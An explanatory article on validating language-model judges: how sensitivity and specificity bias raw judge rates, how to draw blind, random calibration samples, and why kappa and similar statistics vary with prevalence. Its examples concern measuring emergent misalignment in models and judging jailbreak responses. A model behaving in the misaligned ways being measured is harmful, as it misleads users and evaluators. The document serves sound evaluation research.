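# Validating language-model judges and correcting measurements for their errors

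## Why is a judge's raw score a biased measurement?

A language-model judge is a language model that follows a prompt to grade or label outputs, usually those of another model. Researchers use judges to avoid having people read every output when measuring, for example, how often a chatbot answers correctly or complies with harmful requests. The result is usually a raw judge rate, the percentage of outputs that the judge marked as having the property being measured. This generally differs from the true rate, the percentage that people would have marked if they had read every output. It differs for the same reasons that estimates of how common a disease is can be wrong when they are based on a blood test, and epidemiologists worked out the arithmetic long before language models existed.

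### How judges came into use

By 2023 chat assistants were writing open-ended answers that no answer key could grade, and human ratings were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace human raters. They collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions, and more votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) credits that study with helping to establish the practice of using models as judges, and notes that researchers now commonly publish raw judge scores without a correction or confidence interval.

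An agreement rate doesn't show how many of a judge's errors are false alarms and how many are misses. Two judges can each agree with people on 80% of outputs and still report different overall rates. If all of one judge's errors are false alarms, its rate is 20 percentage points too high, while a judge with equal numbers of false alarms and misses gets the rate exactly right.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the summary figure is a win rate. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one output a score or a yes-or-no verdict such as "correct" or "misaligned". Either format can include a reference solution, which can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. On a small set of maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference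 solution.

Researchers often convert numerical ratings into yes-or-no verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied emergent misalignment, in which exposure to a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. Their judge rated each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses nearly the same thresholds and, because the measured rate can change with the threshold, checks whether its ranking of models holds under fifteen combinations of thresholds. Once a researcher fixes a threshold, the rating becomes a binary verdict, and the rest of the argument applies to it unchanged.

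### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know how often a model behaves in a misaligned way. They collect a test set of 4,000 outputs, which a judge grades alone. The judge flags 484 of them, or 12.1%.

To find out what that number is worth, they draw a separate random sample of 400 outputs from the same source, and both the judge and human annotators grade it. A human label is the verdict of one person, or of several people under a fixed rule, and it serves as the standard for the judge. (People disagree and make mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that disagreement is absent or that a predefined protocol resolves it, and the example does the same.) The 400 outputs with both kinds of label form the calibration set. Counting each combination of human label and judge verdict gives a confusion matrix:

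| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans label it misaligned | 18 true positives | 2 misses | 20 |
| Humans label it fine | 30 false alarms | 350 true negatives | 380 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive outputs that the judge marks positive, here 18 of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly negative outputs that the judge marks negative, here 350 of 380, or 0.921. Youden's J is their sum minus one, here 0.82. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that marks truly positive and truly negative outputs positive at the same rate.

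The judge's 0.82 is respectable compared with the values Fiedler estimated, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges grading two models' answers to biology and mathematics questions. Even so, the judge flagged 12% of the outputs in the calibration set, while the human annotators found misaligned behaviour in 5% of them.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Part of any judge's error is random. It comes from which outputs happened to be in the test set, or from borderline cases where the verdict changes between runs. These errors scatter the score around the judge's long-run rate, and the scatter shrinks as the number of outputs grows. Systematic error is a tendency to go wrong in the same direction, and averaging over more outputs does not reduce it.

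Researchers have documented several such tendencies. Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of merit. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve judges chose the longer response more often than human annotators did, but *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict across 21 judges, and in *Judging the Judges* (2026) one model, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred shorter answers. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular slot, often the first. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two very similar answers. Self-preference, which *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines as a judge's excess liking for its own inferior answers over similarly inferior answers from another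 model, is harder to separate from real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' rankings of the same medical answers and found that all eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

Repeating the measurement does not expose errors like these. Norman and colleagues ran each judge three to five times on the same items. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest reliability above 0.95, but their choices between the two answer slots departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

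A judge can overcount harmful outputs by flagging harmless responses whose topic sounds unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for audio-language models, compares its judge with blinded human annotators on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed 3 unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused clearly, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative. The judge would very likely repeat this mistake on another 500 responses from the same models.

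A judge's raw rate is usually wrong even when its mistakes are random rather than systematic. Each mistake on a negative output adds one to the count of positives, and each mistake on a positive output subtracts one, so the mistakes cancel only when there are equally many of each. In the worked example, 30 mistakes raise the count and 2 lower it. The net effect is 28 extra flags in 400 outputs, or 7 percentage points, which is the whole gap between the true rate of 5% and the raw rate of 12%.

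### The raw-rate formula

The same bookkeeping works for any true rate. The test set consists of truly positive outputs and truly negative ones. Among the positives, the judge flags a share equal to its sensitivity. Among the negatives, it flags a share equal to one minus its specificity. Weighting each group by its size and adding gives the rate the judge will report on average:

raw judge rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

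With the example's figures, this is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.079 = 0.045 + 0.075 = 12.0%. The 12.1% in the test set is what we would expect from this judge if the true rate were about 5%.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the same expression for disease tests from the law of total probability and solve it for the true rate, which is the basis of the standard correction. Fiedler notes that the expression also holds for win rates, with "people prefer model A" replacing "the output is positive". Suppose people prefer A in 70% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judged win rate is then 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 62%, so the judge understates A's lead even though it favours neither model. Shuffling the order of the answers, which Zheng and colleagues suggest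 as a remedy for position bias, stops one model from benefiting from its position but does not correct this shrinkage towards 50%.

### Which way the bias points

Subtracting the true rate from the raw rate leaves the false alarms minus the misses, each as a share of all outputs. When positives are scarce there are few opportunities to miss one and many to raise a false alarm, so the raw rate comes out too high. When positives are plentiful the balance tips the other way. For the judge in the worked example:

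| True rate | Expected raw judge rate | Bias, in points | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% | +7.9 | 0% |
| 1% | 8.7% | +7.7 | 10% |
| 5% | 12.0% | +7.0 | 38% |
| 20% | 24.3% | +4.3 | 74% |
| 44% | 44.0% | 0.0 | 90% |
| 80% | 73.6% | −6.4 | 98% |
| 100% | 90.0% | −10.0 | 100% |

Lee and colleagues give the exact turning point as the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, or (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]. Here that is about 44%. At that value the raw rate is right by coincidence, even though the judge makes just as many individual mistakes.

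Whether a rate counts as low or high therefore depends on the judge. The judge that Liu and colleagues used had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989 against human labels on 320 responses, so its turning point is near 7%. Their main experimental conditions produced far more misalignment than that, so the judge should undercount, and on the whole it did. When the prompt contained examples of bad financial advice, people found 31.3% of responses misaligned and the judge 27.5%. In a parallel condition with sports advice, both rates were 26.3%. A separate audit of 80 outputs confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 more failures, though the sample deliberately included cases near the threshold and so probably exaggerates how often the judge misses failures. The *SARSteer* judge, by contrast, has a turning point of about 89%, so it is reasonable for that study to treat its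 judged attack success rates, the shares of attacks that drew an unsafe response, as upper bounds.

A low true rate does not guarantee an overcount. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) re-examines a coronavirus survey in Andorra in which 9.7% of people tested positive for antibodies. The test produced no false positives among 48 uninfected people and missed about 8% of infected ones. If its specificity really was perfect, the only errors in the survey were missed infections, and correcting for them raises the figure to 10.5%.

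### Why a larger test set does not help

The formula does not include the number of outputs, so the bias remains however large the test set is. A larger set only brings the observed share closer to the judge's long-run raw rate, which differs from the true rate. Habibzadeh and colleagues also simulated a population in which exactly 20% had a disease, using a test with about 93% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Across 200,000 samples of 300 people each, the average share of positive tests was 27%.

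More data can make a judge's raw score more misleading, because the error bars shrink around the wrong value. The judge flagged 484 of 4,000 outputs, which gives a conventional 95% confidence interval of 11.1% to 13.1%. With 40,000 outputs and the same share of flags, the interval would be 11.8% to 12.4%. The estimate of the true rate from the human labels is 5%, with a wider interval of roughly 3% to 8% because there are only 400 labels. Both of the judge's intervals lie entirely above that range.

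### Why false alarms dominate when the behaviour is rare

Alignment researchers often look for uncommon behaviour, and this is where raw scores are most misleading. In the worked example, the judge misclassifies 10% of the misaligned outputs and 8% of the others, but the others outnumber the misaligned ones by 19 to 1. The judge therefore correctly flags 18 misaligned outputs and wrongly flags about 30 of the 380 others, so only 38% of the flagged outputs are misaligned.

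Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as the true-positive part of the raw rate divided by the whole of it:

positive predictive value = (true rate × sensitivity) / [true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)]

As a rule of thumb, most of a judge's flags are wrong once its false-alarm rate exceeds the rate of the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand outputs, only about 8% of the flags from a judge with 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity would be correct.

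Medical tests have the same problem, even though they are much more accurate. Edwards and colleagues use the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test with an estimated sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969. Those figures imply that the true rate was 2.4% and that about 7 of the 12 positives were false. The estimated rate is very rough, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

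Improving a judge can make its raw rate less accurate. If the judge in the worked example caught every misaligned output and its specificity stayed the same, the expected raw rate would rise from 12.0% to 12.5%, because misses would no longer offset some of the false alarms. Raising specificity to 0.99 without changing sensitivity would lower the rate to about 5.5%. When the behaviour is rare, the accuracy of the raw rate depends almost entirely on specificity.

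The bias also distorts comparisons between models. Rearranging the formula gives raw judge rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, a straight line that starts at 7.9% and rises by 0.82 percentage points for every percentage point of real misalignment. Suppose a new training method eliminates the behaviour, so the true rate falls from 5% to zero. The raw rate falls only from 12.0% to 7.9%, and anyone who reads only the judge's scores will conclude that the method removed about a third of the problem. Even this calculation assumes that the judge's false-alarm and miss rates are the same for both models' outputs.

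## How should the human-labelled calibration set be drawn?

The 400 human labels in the worked example can be used to estimate the judge's errors on the other 4,000 outputs because the researchers drew the labelled outputs at random from the same source and nobody had adjusted the judge to fit the labels. Both conditions are easy to violate, and the simplest safeguard is to work in a fixed order. Researchers first decide what they want to estimate, write the labelling rule and draw the sample. People label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researchers then run the judge in its final form and only then compare its verdicts with the human labels.

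### Deciding what to estimate

"How often the model is misaligned" is too vague to sample from, because the rate depends on the prompts, the model's settings and which outputs count in the denominator. Liu and colleagues, for instance, counted a response as misaligned only if it was also coherent. A team using their definition has to decide whether to measure misaligned responses as a share of all responses or only of coherent ones, and sample accordingly.

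If the study compares models, each model needs its own human labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises drawing a separate random sample for each model or prompt under comparison. If the models answered the same questions, people should label every model's answer to each sampled question.

### Writing the labelling rule

People often don't know their own criteria until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool searched for code or judge prompts that reproduced their grades. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.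 Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Annotators' criteria can change as they label, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The first fifty labels in a calibration set may therefore reflect different criteria from the last fifty, and comparing the judge with them will count people's changes of mind as judge errors. To settle the criteria beforehand, annotators can grade a few dozen outputs that will never enter the calibration set, argue about them, rewrite the rule until it stops changing, and freeze it. One practitioner thought everybody should have to look at 20 examples first.

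Sometimes the calibration set still contains a case that nobody foresaw. The team can apply the rule as written and note the problem, or change the rule and relabel everything. If the judge's prompt has to change too, the team needs a new calibration set.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because a new model can produce outputs that nobody anticipated. Their study was small and gave each participant at most 40 minutes with the tool, so we can't tell from it how much the criteria would still drift after a careful pilot. But a frozen rule only has to stay the same during one measurement, and can be revised before the next.

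### Drawing outputs at random

A simple random sample gives every output the same chance of being labelled, so easy and hard cases appear in roughly the same proportions as in the test set. Kim (2026) writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample instead, report good agreement, and then rely on the judge alone. But agreement varies a great deal with the material. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, chance-corrected agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions (1 is perfect), so the agreement measured on a convenience sample could fall almost anywhere in that range.

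Leaving out hard cases does similar damage. The judge in the worked example agreed with people on 368 of 400 outputs, or 92%. If the annotators had set aside the 60 hardest outputs, and those contained 24 of the judge's 32 errors, agreement on the other 340 would have been 98%.

The most tempting shortcut is to label only the outputs that the judge flagged, since most of the interesting ones are there. In the worked example, people would read 484 flagged outputs and find about 180 of them misaligned. That reveals the false alarms and puts a floor of about 4.5% under the true rate. It reveals none of the roughly 20 misaligned outputs among the 3,516 that the judge passed. Every misaligned output in such a sample is one the judge caught, so sensitivity comes out at 100% however bad the judge is. (Specificity comes out at zero, because every acceptable output in the sample is a false alarm.)

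Outputs don't need equal chances of being selected for labelling, as long as the researchers know what those chances are. Kim treats the process as a two-stage sample, in which the judge rates every output and people rate a subsample with probabilities that the investigator sets. Each label is then weighted by the inverse of its output's chance of selection. A team that can label 400 outputs might draw 200 from the 484 that the judge flagged and 200 from the 3,516 that it passed. Each labelled output then stands for 2.4 outputs if it was flagged and 17.6 if it was passed. The team should expect to find about 75 misaligned outputs in the flagged sample and one in the passed sample. Without weights, these labels would give a misalignment rate of 19% and a judge sensitivity of 99%, whereas the weighted estimates are 5% and 91%.

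Sampling items by the judge's verdict can also make the estimated rate more precise. The judge has to be in its final form before the sample is drawn, because the draw uses its verdicts.

One easy check on any simple random draw is to compare the judge's average on labelled and unlabelled outputs. In the worked example, the judge flagged 12.0% of the calibration set and 12.1% of the test set, which is reassuring. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, runs checks of this kind and issues warnings, but they can miss a sample that lacks the hard cases, because its share of flags might still be right.

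Arawjo also simulated annotators who favoured suspicious or borderline outputs, then used their labels to correct statistical tests for judge bias. Tests on independent groups of outputs had false-positive rates above the intended 5%, and the rates were highest when the selection was strong. Most paired tests, which compare conditions on the same items, stayed near 5% on average. A team that can't sample at random should therefore prefer a paired comparison and disclose how it chose the items to label.

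### Keeping the tuning set separate

A judge's prompt rarely works well at the first attempt, so researchers try it on labelled outputs, read the cases where the judge disagrees with the labels, and rewrite it. The labels used this way form the tuning set. Researchers can't use the same labels to report the judge's error rates.

Suppose the team in the worked example reads its 30 false alarms and adds instructions that remove 20 of them. On fresh outputs, where the false alarms have partly different causes, the same instructions remove only 10 in every 30. The team would report a false-alarm rate of 2.6% for a judge whose real rate is 5.3%. A correction based on the lower figure would leave about 2.5 percentage points of false alarms in an estimate whose true value is only 5%.

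The same thing happens if nobody reads the disagreements and the team just keeps the prompt with the best score. If ten prompts would each agree with people on 92% of outputs in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 96% on average over 100 labels. Real prompts share many of their errors, which makes the bias smaller, but it is always upward.

Arawjo compares even informal tweaking of the judge after seeing the disagreements to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one reaches significance. Teams can avoid this by splitting off the tuning set at random before anyone looks at the data, or by collecting it in a pilot. Any examples in the judge's prompt must also come from the tuning set. Two of the practitioners Shankar and colleagues observed wanted to use their own graded outputs as examples in the prompt, which is fine as long as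 those grades aren't also used to test the judge. If the calibration set shows that the judge is too weak, the team can improve it but will need new labels to test the new version.

### Labelling blind

Several studies reviewed by Shankar and colleagues found that people tend to over-trust AI systems. An annotator who sees the judge's verdict first will probably adopt it in some borderline cases, which removes the very disagreements the calibration set is meant to reveal. In Arawjo's demonstrations, the annotators also don't know which condition an output came from, so their hopes for a new method can't bias the labels. If a sample contains only flagged outputs, anyone who knows the design knows the verdict, so annotators should receive flagged and passed outputs shuffled together.

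Annotators should not see the judge's verdicts until the human labels are final. Rechecking only the cases where judge and human disagree, and correcting the human's mistakes, can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecks the cases where both made the same mistake. If annotators disagree among themselves, the rule for resolving the disagreement should also be applied before anyone sees a verdict.

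The judge has to run with the same model version, prompt, settings and threshold on the calibration set and the set being measured. Its error rates may also change when it grades a different model's outputs.

### How many labels

Only 20 of the 400 labelled outputs help estimate the judge's sensitivity, because people found only 20 to be misaligned. The judge caught 18 of them, which gives an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.99. The data are therefore consistent with a judge that misses almost a third of misaligned outputs and with one that misses about one in eighty. The other 380 outputs give a much more precise estimate of specificity, with an interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.95.

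The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of 0.77 to 1.03 for sensitivity, which cannot exceed 1. Arawjo tested methods for computing intervals on simulated yes-or-no data with samples of 15 to 100. Intervals from the textbook formula contained the true value only 83% of the time, and 17% in the worst setting. Exact intervals contained it 98% of the time, and at least 95% in every setting. Wilson intervals, which are somewhat narrower, contained it 95% of the time on average and 91% in the worst setting.

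The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is. For a judge that catches 90% of the positives in the sample:

| Positives with a label | Exact 95% interval for sensitivity | Random labels needed if the true rate is 5% | If the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.78 to 0.97 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
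| 200 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

At a true rate of 5%, the last row means labelling as many outputs as the whole test set contains, which makes the judge unnecessary.

Oversampling can supply more positives, but oversampling flagged outputs helps less than one might hope, because the judge caught all the positives this adds and sensitivity also depends on the ones it missed. In the design with 200 flags and 200 passes, estimated sensitivity is 100% if labellers find no misses, 91% if they find one and 84% if they find two. It is better to oversample on something that predicts the behaviour independently of the verdict, such as prompts known to provoke it or flags from a second judge. Some of the remaining outputs still need labels, and these should also be sampled with known probabilities. Borrowing positives from another model that misbehaves more often is cheaper, but it assumes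 that the judge makes the same errors on both models.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and evalstats reports no corrected statistics below 15. The floor of 15 is a judgement call. In Arawjo's simulations, it was about where it became hardest to control false positives without losing the power to detect real differences. Other researchers had also found that prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's average by its average error on labelled outputs, performs poorly with very few labels. To decide how much the judge's scores should count, evalstats blends an estimate from the data with a stabilising value. The estimate makes up half the blend at 20 labels and 60% at 30, which is consistent with the target of 30.

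These numbers are meant for comparing averages, and the main simulations used yes-or-no outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.5, which implies equal numbers of positives and negatives. They are a poor guide when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 5%, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 21% chance of containing no positives, and a sample of 15 has a 46% chance.

A judge can match the human labels on all 30 items in a small sample and still have an error rate of nearly 12%. Since the correction would treat that judge as error-free, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

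### Choosing which items to label

Labels are expensive, so several research groups have looked for more efficient alternatives to a simple random draw. The conservative option is to divide the outputs into strata and sample each at its own known rate. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for checking judges of search results. Kim calculates how many labels it saves when the judge predicts human ratings well in one stratum and badly in another. In one example with 500 outputs in each stratum, 94 labels, 33 from the first and 61 from the second, give the same precision as 200 human labels without a judge. A careless split needs 195 labels to match that. Compared with sampling both strata at the same rate, though, the method needed at most 12.9% fewer labels, and the saving barely exceeded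 2% when the judge's quality differed only moderately between strata. A better reason to stratify is to guarantee some labels from small strata.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's ratings correlate with human ratings from as few as five human labels, but gives up on keeping the estimate unbiased. Other language models rate every item, which is cheap, and the method calculates how well the judge correlates with those models over the whole set. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and picks the one whose correlation is closest to that of the whole set. People label only that subset. The idea is that a subset that is typical of how the judge agrees with other models should also be typical of how it agrees with people.

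They tested this method with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings (75 combinations), using budgets of 5 to 50 labels from pools of 300 and repeating each trial 40 times. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It had the smaller error in 84% of comparisons when errors were averaged over the 40 trials, but in only 54% of single trials, so a team that uses it once has little more than an even chance of doing better than a random draw. The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. With 50 labels, the method did better than random selection in fewer than half of the single trials on two of the four correlation measures.

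In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (2025), Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting items for estimating the intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of ratings match. They reported up to 41% better precision than random sampling. They also found that one method, which groups similar items into clusters before selecting, can reduce the error when labels are scarce. Their bound on the number of labels required assumes normally distributed ratings, which yes-or-no verdicts are not.

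The usual confidence intervals and corrections don't apply to a subset chosen by *Metric Match*, because they assume random selection or known selection probabilities. The choice also depends on the other models. If they make the same mistakes as the judge, a subset can seem typical across all of them and still misrepresent how the judge compares with people. Unell and colleagues found cases in which their method was worse than random selection, and they attribute these to a weak link between the two kinds of error. A correlation, like an agreement rate, also doesn't separate false alarms from misses. The method makes most sense early on, when a team with a handful of expert labels has to decide whether a judge is worth developing. The labels used to correct a published rate should still be drawn at random.

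## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they hide?

Once the human labels are final, researchers compare them with the judge's verdicts. Most papers report agreement as a single number, and about a dozen such statistics are in common use. In the worked example's calibration set, they range from 0.38 to 0.92, though all are computed from the same four counts: 18 true positives, 2 misses, 30 false alarms and 350 true negatives.

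### The statistics and their formulas

Let p be the share of outputs that people mark positive (0.05), q the share that the judge marks positive (0.12), and a the share on which people and the judge agree (0.92).

| Statistic | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | a = (true positives + true negatives) / all outputs | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − c) / (1 − c), where c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.49 |
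| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (a − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2m(1 − m) and m = (p + q) / 2 | 0.91 |
| Linear correlation | covariance / product of the standard deviations | 0.55 |
| Precision | true positives / all flags | 0.375 |
| F1 | 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses) | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.91 |

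Percent agreement includes agreement that takes no skill. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 95% of these outputs, more than the real judge does. Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this. It compares the judge's agreement with that of two raters who label outputs at random, one marking 5% positive and the other 12%. Those two would agree on 84.2% of outputs, almost always because both labeled the output negative. A perfect judge would exceed that by 15.8 percentage points. The real judge exceeded it by 7.8, which is 49% of the possible improvement, or a kappa of 0.49.

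Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It calculates the expected disagreement from both raters' pooled labels, so it treats the human and the judge as interchangeable. It can handle more than two raters, missing labels and any type of rating. For two raters and yes-or-no labels, it's almost the same as kappa.

Gwet designed AC1 for data in which one label is rare and kappa looks surprisingly low. The idea is that raters guess only on hard items, and that few items are hard when nearly all the labels fall in one category. With two labels, AC1 treats as chance agreement the same amount (0.156 here) that alpha treats as chance disagreement, so the same data can give an AC1 of 0.91 and an alpha of 0.49. The higher number isn't more trustworthy, since the judge that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.95 and a kappa of zero.

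For ratings on a scale, researchers usually report weighted kappa, which charges more for larger disagreements. The most common penalty is the squared distance, so ratings one point apart cost 1 and ratings four points apart cost 16:

weighted kappa = 1 − average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance

With squared penalties, this works out to

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / [variance of human ratings + variance of judge ratings + (difference in means)²]

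With only two categories it reduces to ordinary kappa.

Linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the judge's ratings and the human ratings follow a straight-line relationship. Rank (Spearman) correlation is the same calculation on the ranks, so it measures only how similarly the judge and the humans order the outputs. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two correlations are identical. Adding a constant to every judge rating changes neither correlation. If a judge rates every output 10 points higher than people do on a 100-point scale, its ratings correlate perfectly with theirs, but a fixed threshold will put some outputs in the wrong category.

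Precision is the positive predictive value from the first section, the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and it does not count true negatives. Balanced accuracy is Youden's J rescaled as (J + 1) / 2, so a worthless judge scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

### Why kappa changes when the judge does not

Suppose the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.921 and grades outputs in which the behaviour is more or less common:

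| True rate | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Correlation | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 92% | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.82 as the true rate goes from 5% to 50%, although the judge's accuracy on each kind of output stays the same. Percent agreement barely moves, but the agreement expected by chance falls from 84% to 50%. Kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the judge closes, which is 8 of 16 percentage points at the 5% rate and 41 of 50 at the 50% rate.

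Written in terms of J, the dependence is explicit:

kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

When half the outputs are positive, the denominator is one half and kappa equals J. As the behaviour becomes rarer, the numerator shrinks towards zero, but q never falls below the false-alarm rate. Kappa therefore approaches zero for any judge with imperfect specificity.

Kappa's dependence on the true rate is partly useful. At a true rate of 5%, kappa is low because most of the judge's flags are wrong, which matters to anyone who plans to read the flagged outputs. But the dependence also means that kappa describes a judge and a dataset together. A team that gets 0.82 when validating its judge on a balanced set can't expect the same kappa in a deployment where 1% of outputs are misaligned, since the same judge would score 0.17 there. It also can't compare two judges' kappas if they come from datasets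 with different true rates.

Researchers often translate kappa into words using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. The kappa of the judge in the table is "slight" at a true rate of 1%, "moderate" at 5%, "substantial" at 20% and "almost perfect" at 50%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 400 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the example's kappa runs from about 0.35 to 0.64, which spans "fair" to "substantial".

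### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers comparing models should choose the judge with the highest J. They want a statistic that doesn't depend on how common positives are in the labelled set, doesn't change when "safe" rather than "unsafe" counts as positive, and gives equal weight to both kinds of output. Accuracy and kappa depend on how common positives are, and precision and F1 depend on both that and which class counts as positive. They also object that kappa and alpha were built to measure consistency between two fallible annotators, and that there is no reason to correct for chance if the human label is the standard.

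Their main argument uses the straight line from the first section, whose slope is J. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, a higher J preserves more of the true difference between the models. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy because it ranks judges in the same order as J and is easier to read.

In one example with 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and has a specificity of 0.85. Judge B catches 57% and has a specificity of 0.92. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), by 0.61 to 0.49. Balanced accuracy always orders judges the same way as J. In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models to rank, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best in 75% of scenarios, compared with 68%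 for accuracy and 62% for F1.

The simulation is a weak guide to choosing a judge in practice, though. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than a coin toss. They spread the models' true violation rates between 1% and 50%. When they tested rare behaviour, they made it rare in the labelled set used to pick the judge, not in the models being ranked.

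The deeper problem is that J takes no account of how noisy the judge's count is. False alarms don't just shift the raw rate, they also add sampling variation, and when the behaviour is rare they can supply most of it. To detect a given small difference between two models, a team needs a number of outputs proportional to

q(1 − q) / J²

Judges A and B above are nearly tied on this measure. In another example from the paper, where 20% of outputs are positive, one judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, while the other has a sensitivity of 0.20 and no false positives. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, but the second needs about 25% fewer outputs to detect the same difference because its count includes no false positives.

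The gap can be far larger when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so its J is 0.85, and another has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.995, so its J is 0.745. At a true rate of 1%, the first judge flags about 11% of outputs, and about 9% of those flags are correct. The second flags 1.2%, and 60% of those flags are correct. A team that chose the first judge for its higher J would need about six times as many outputs to detect a small change in the rate as it would with the second.

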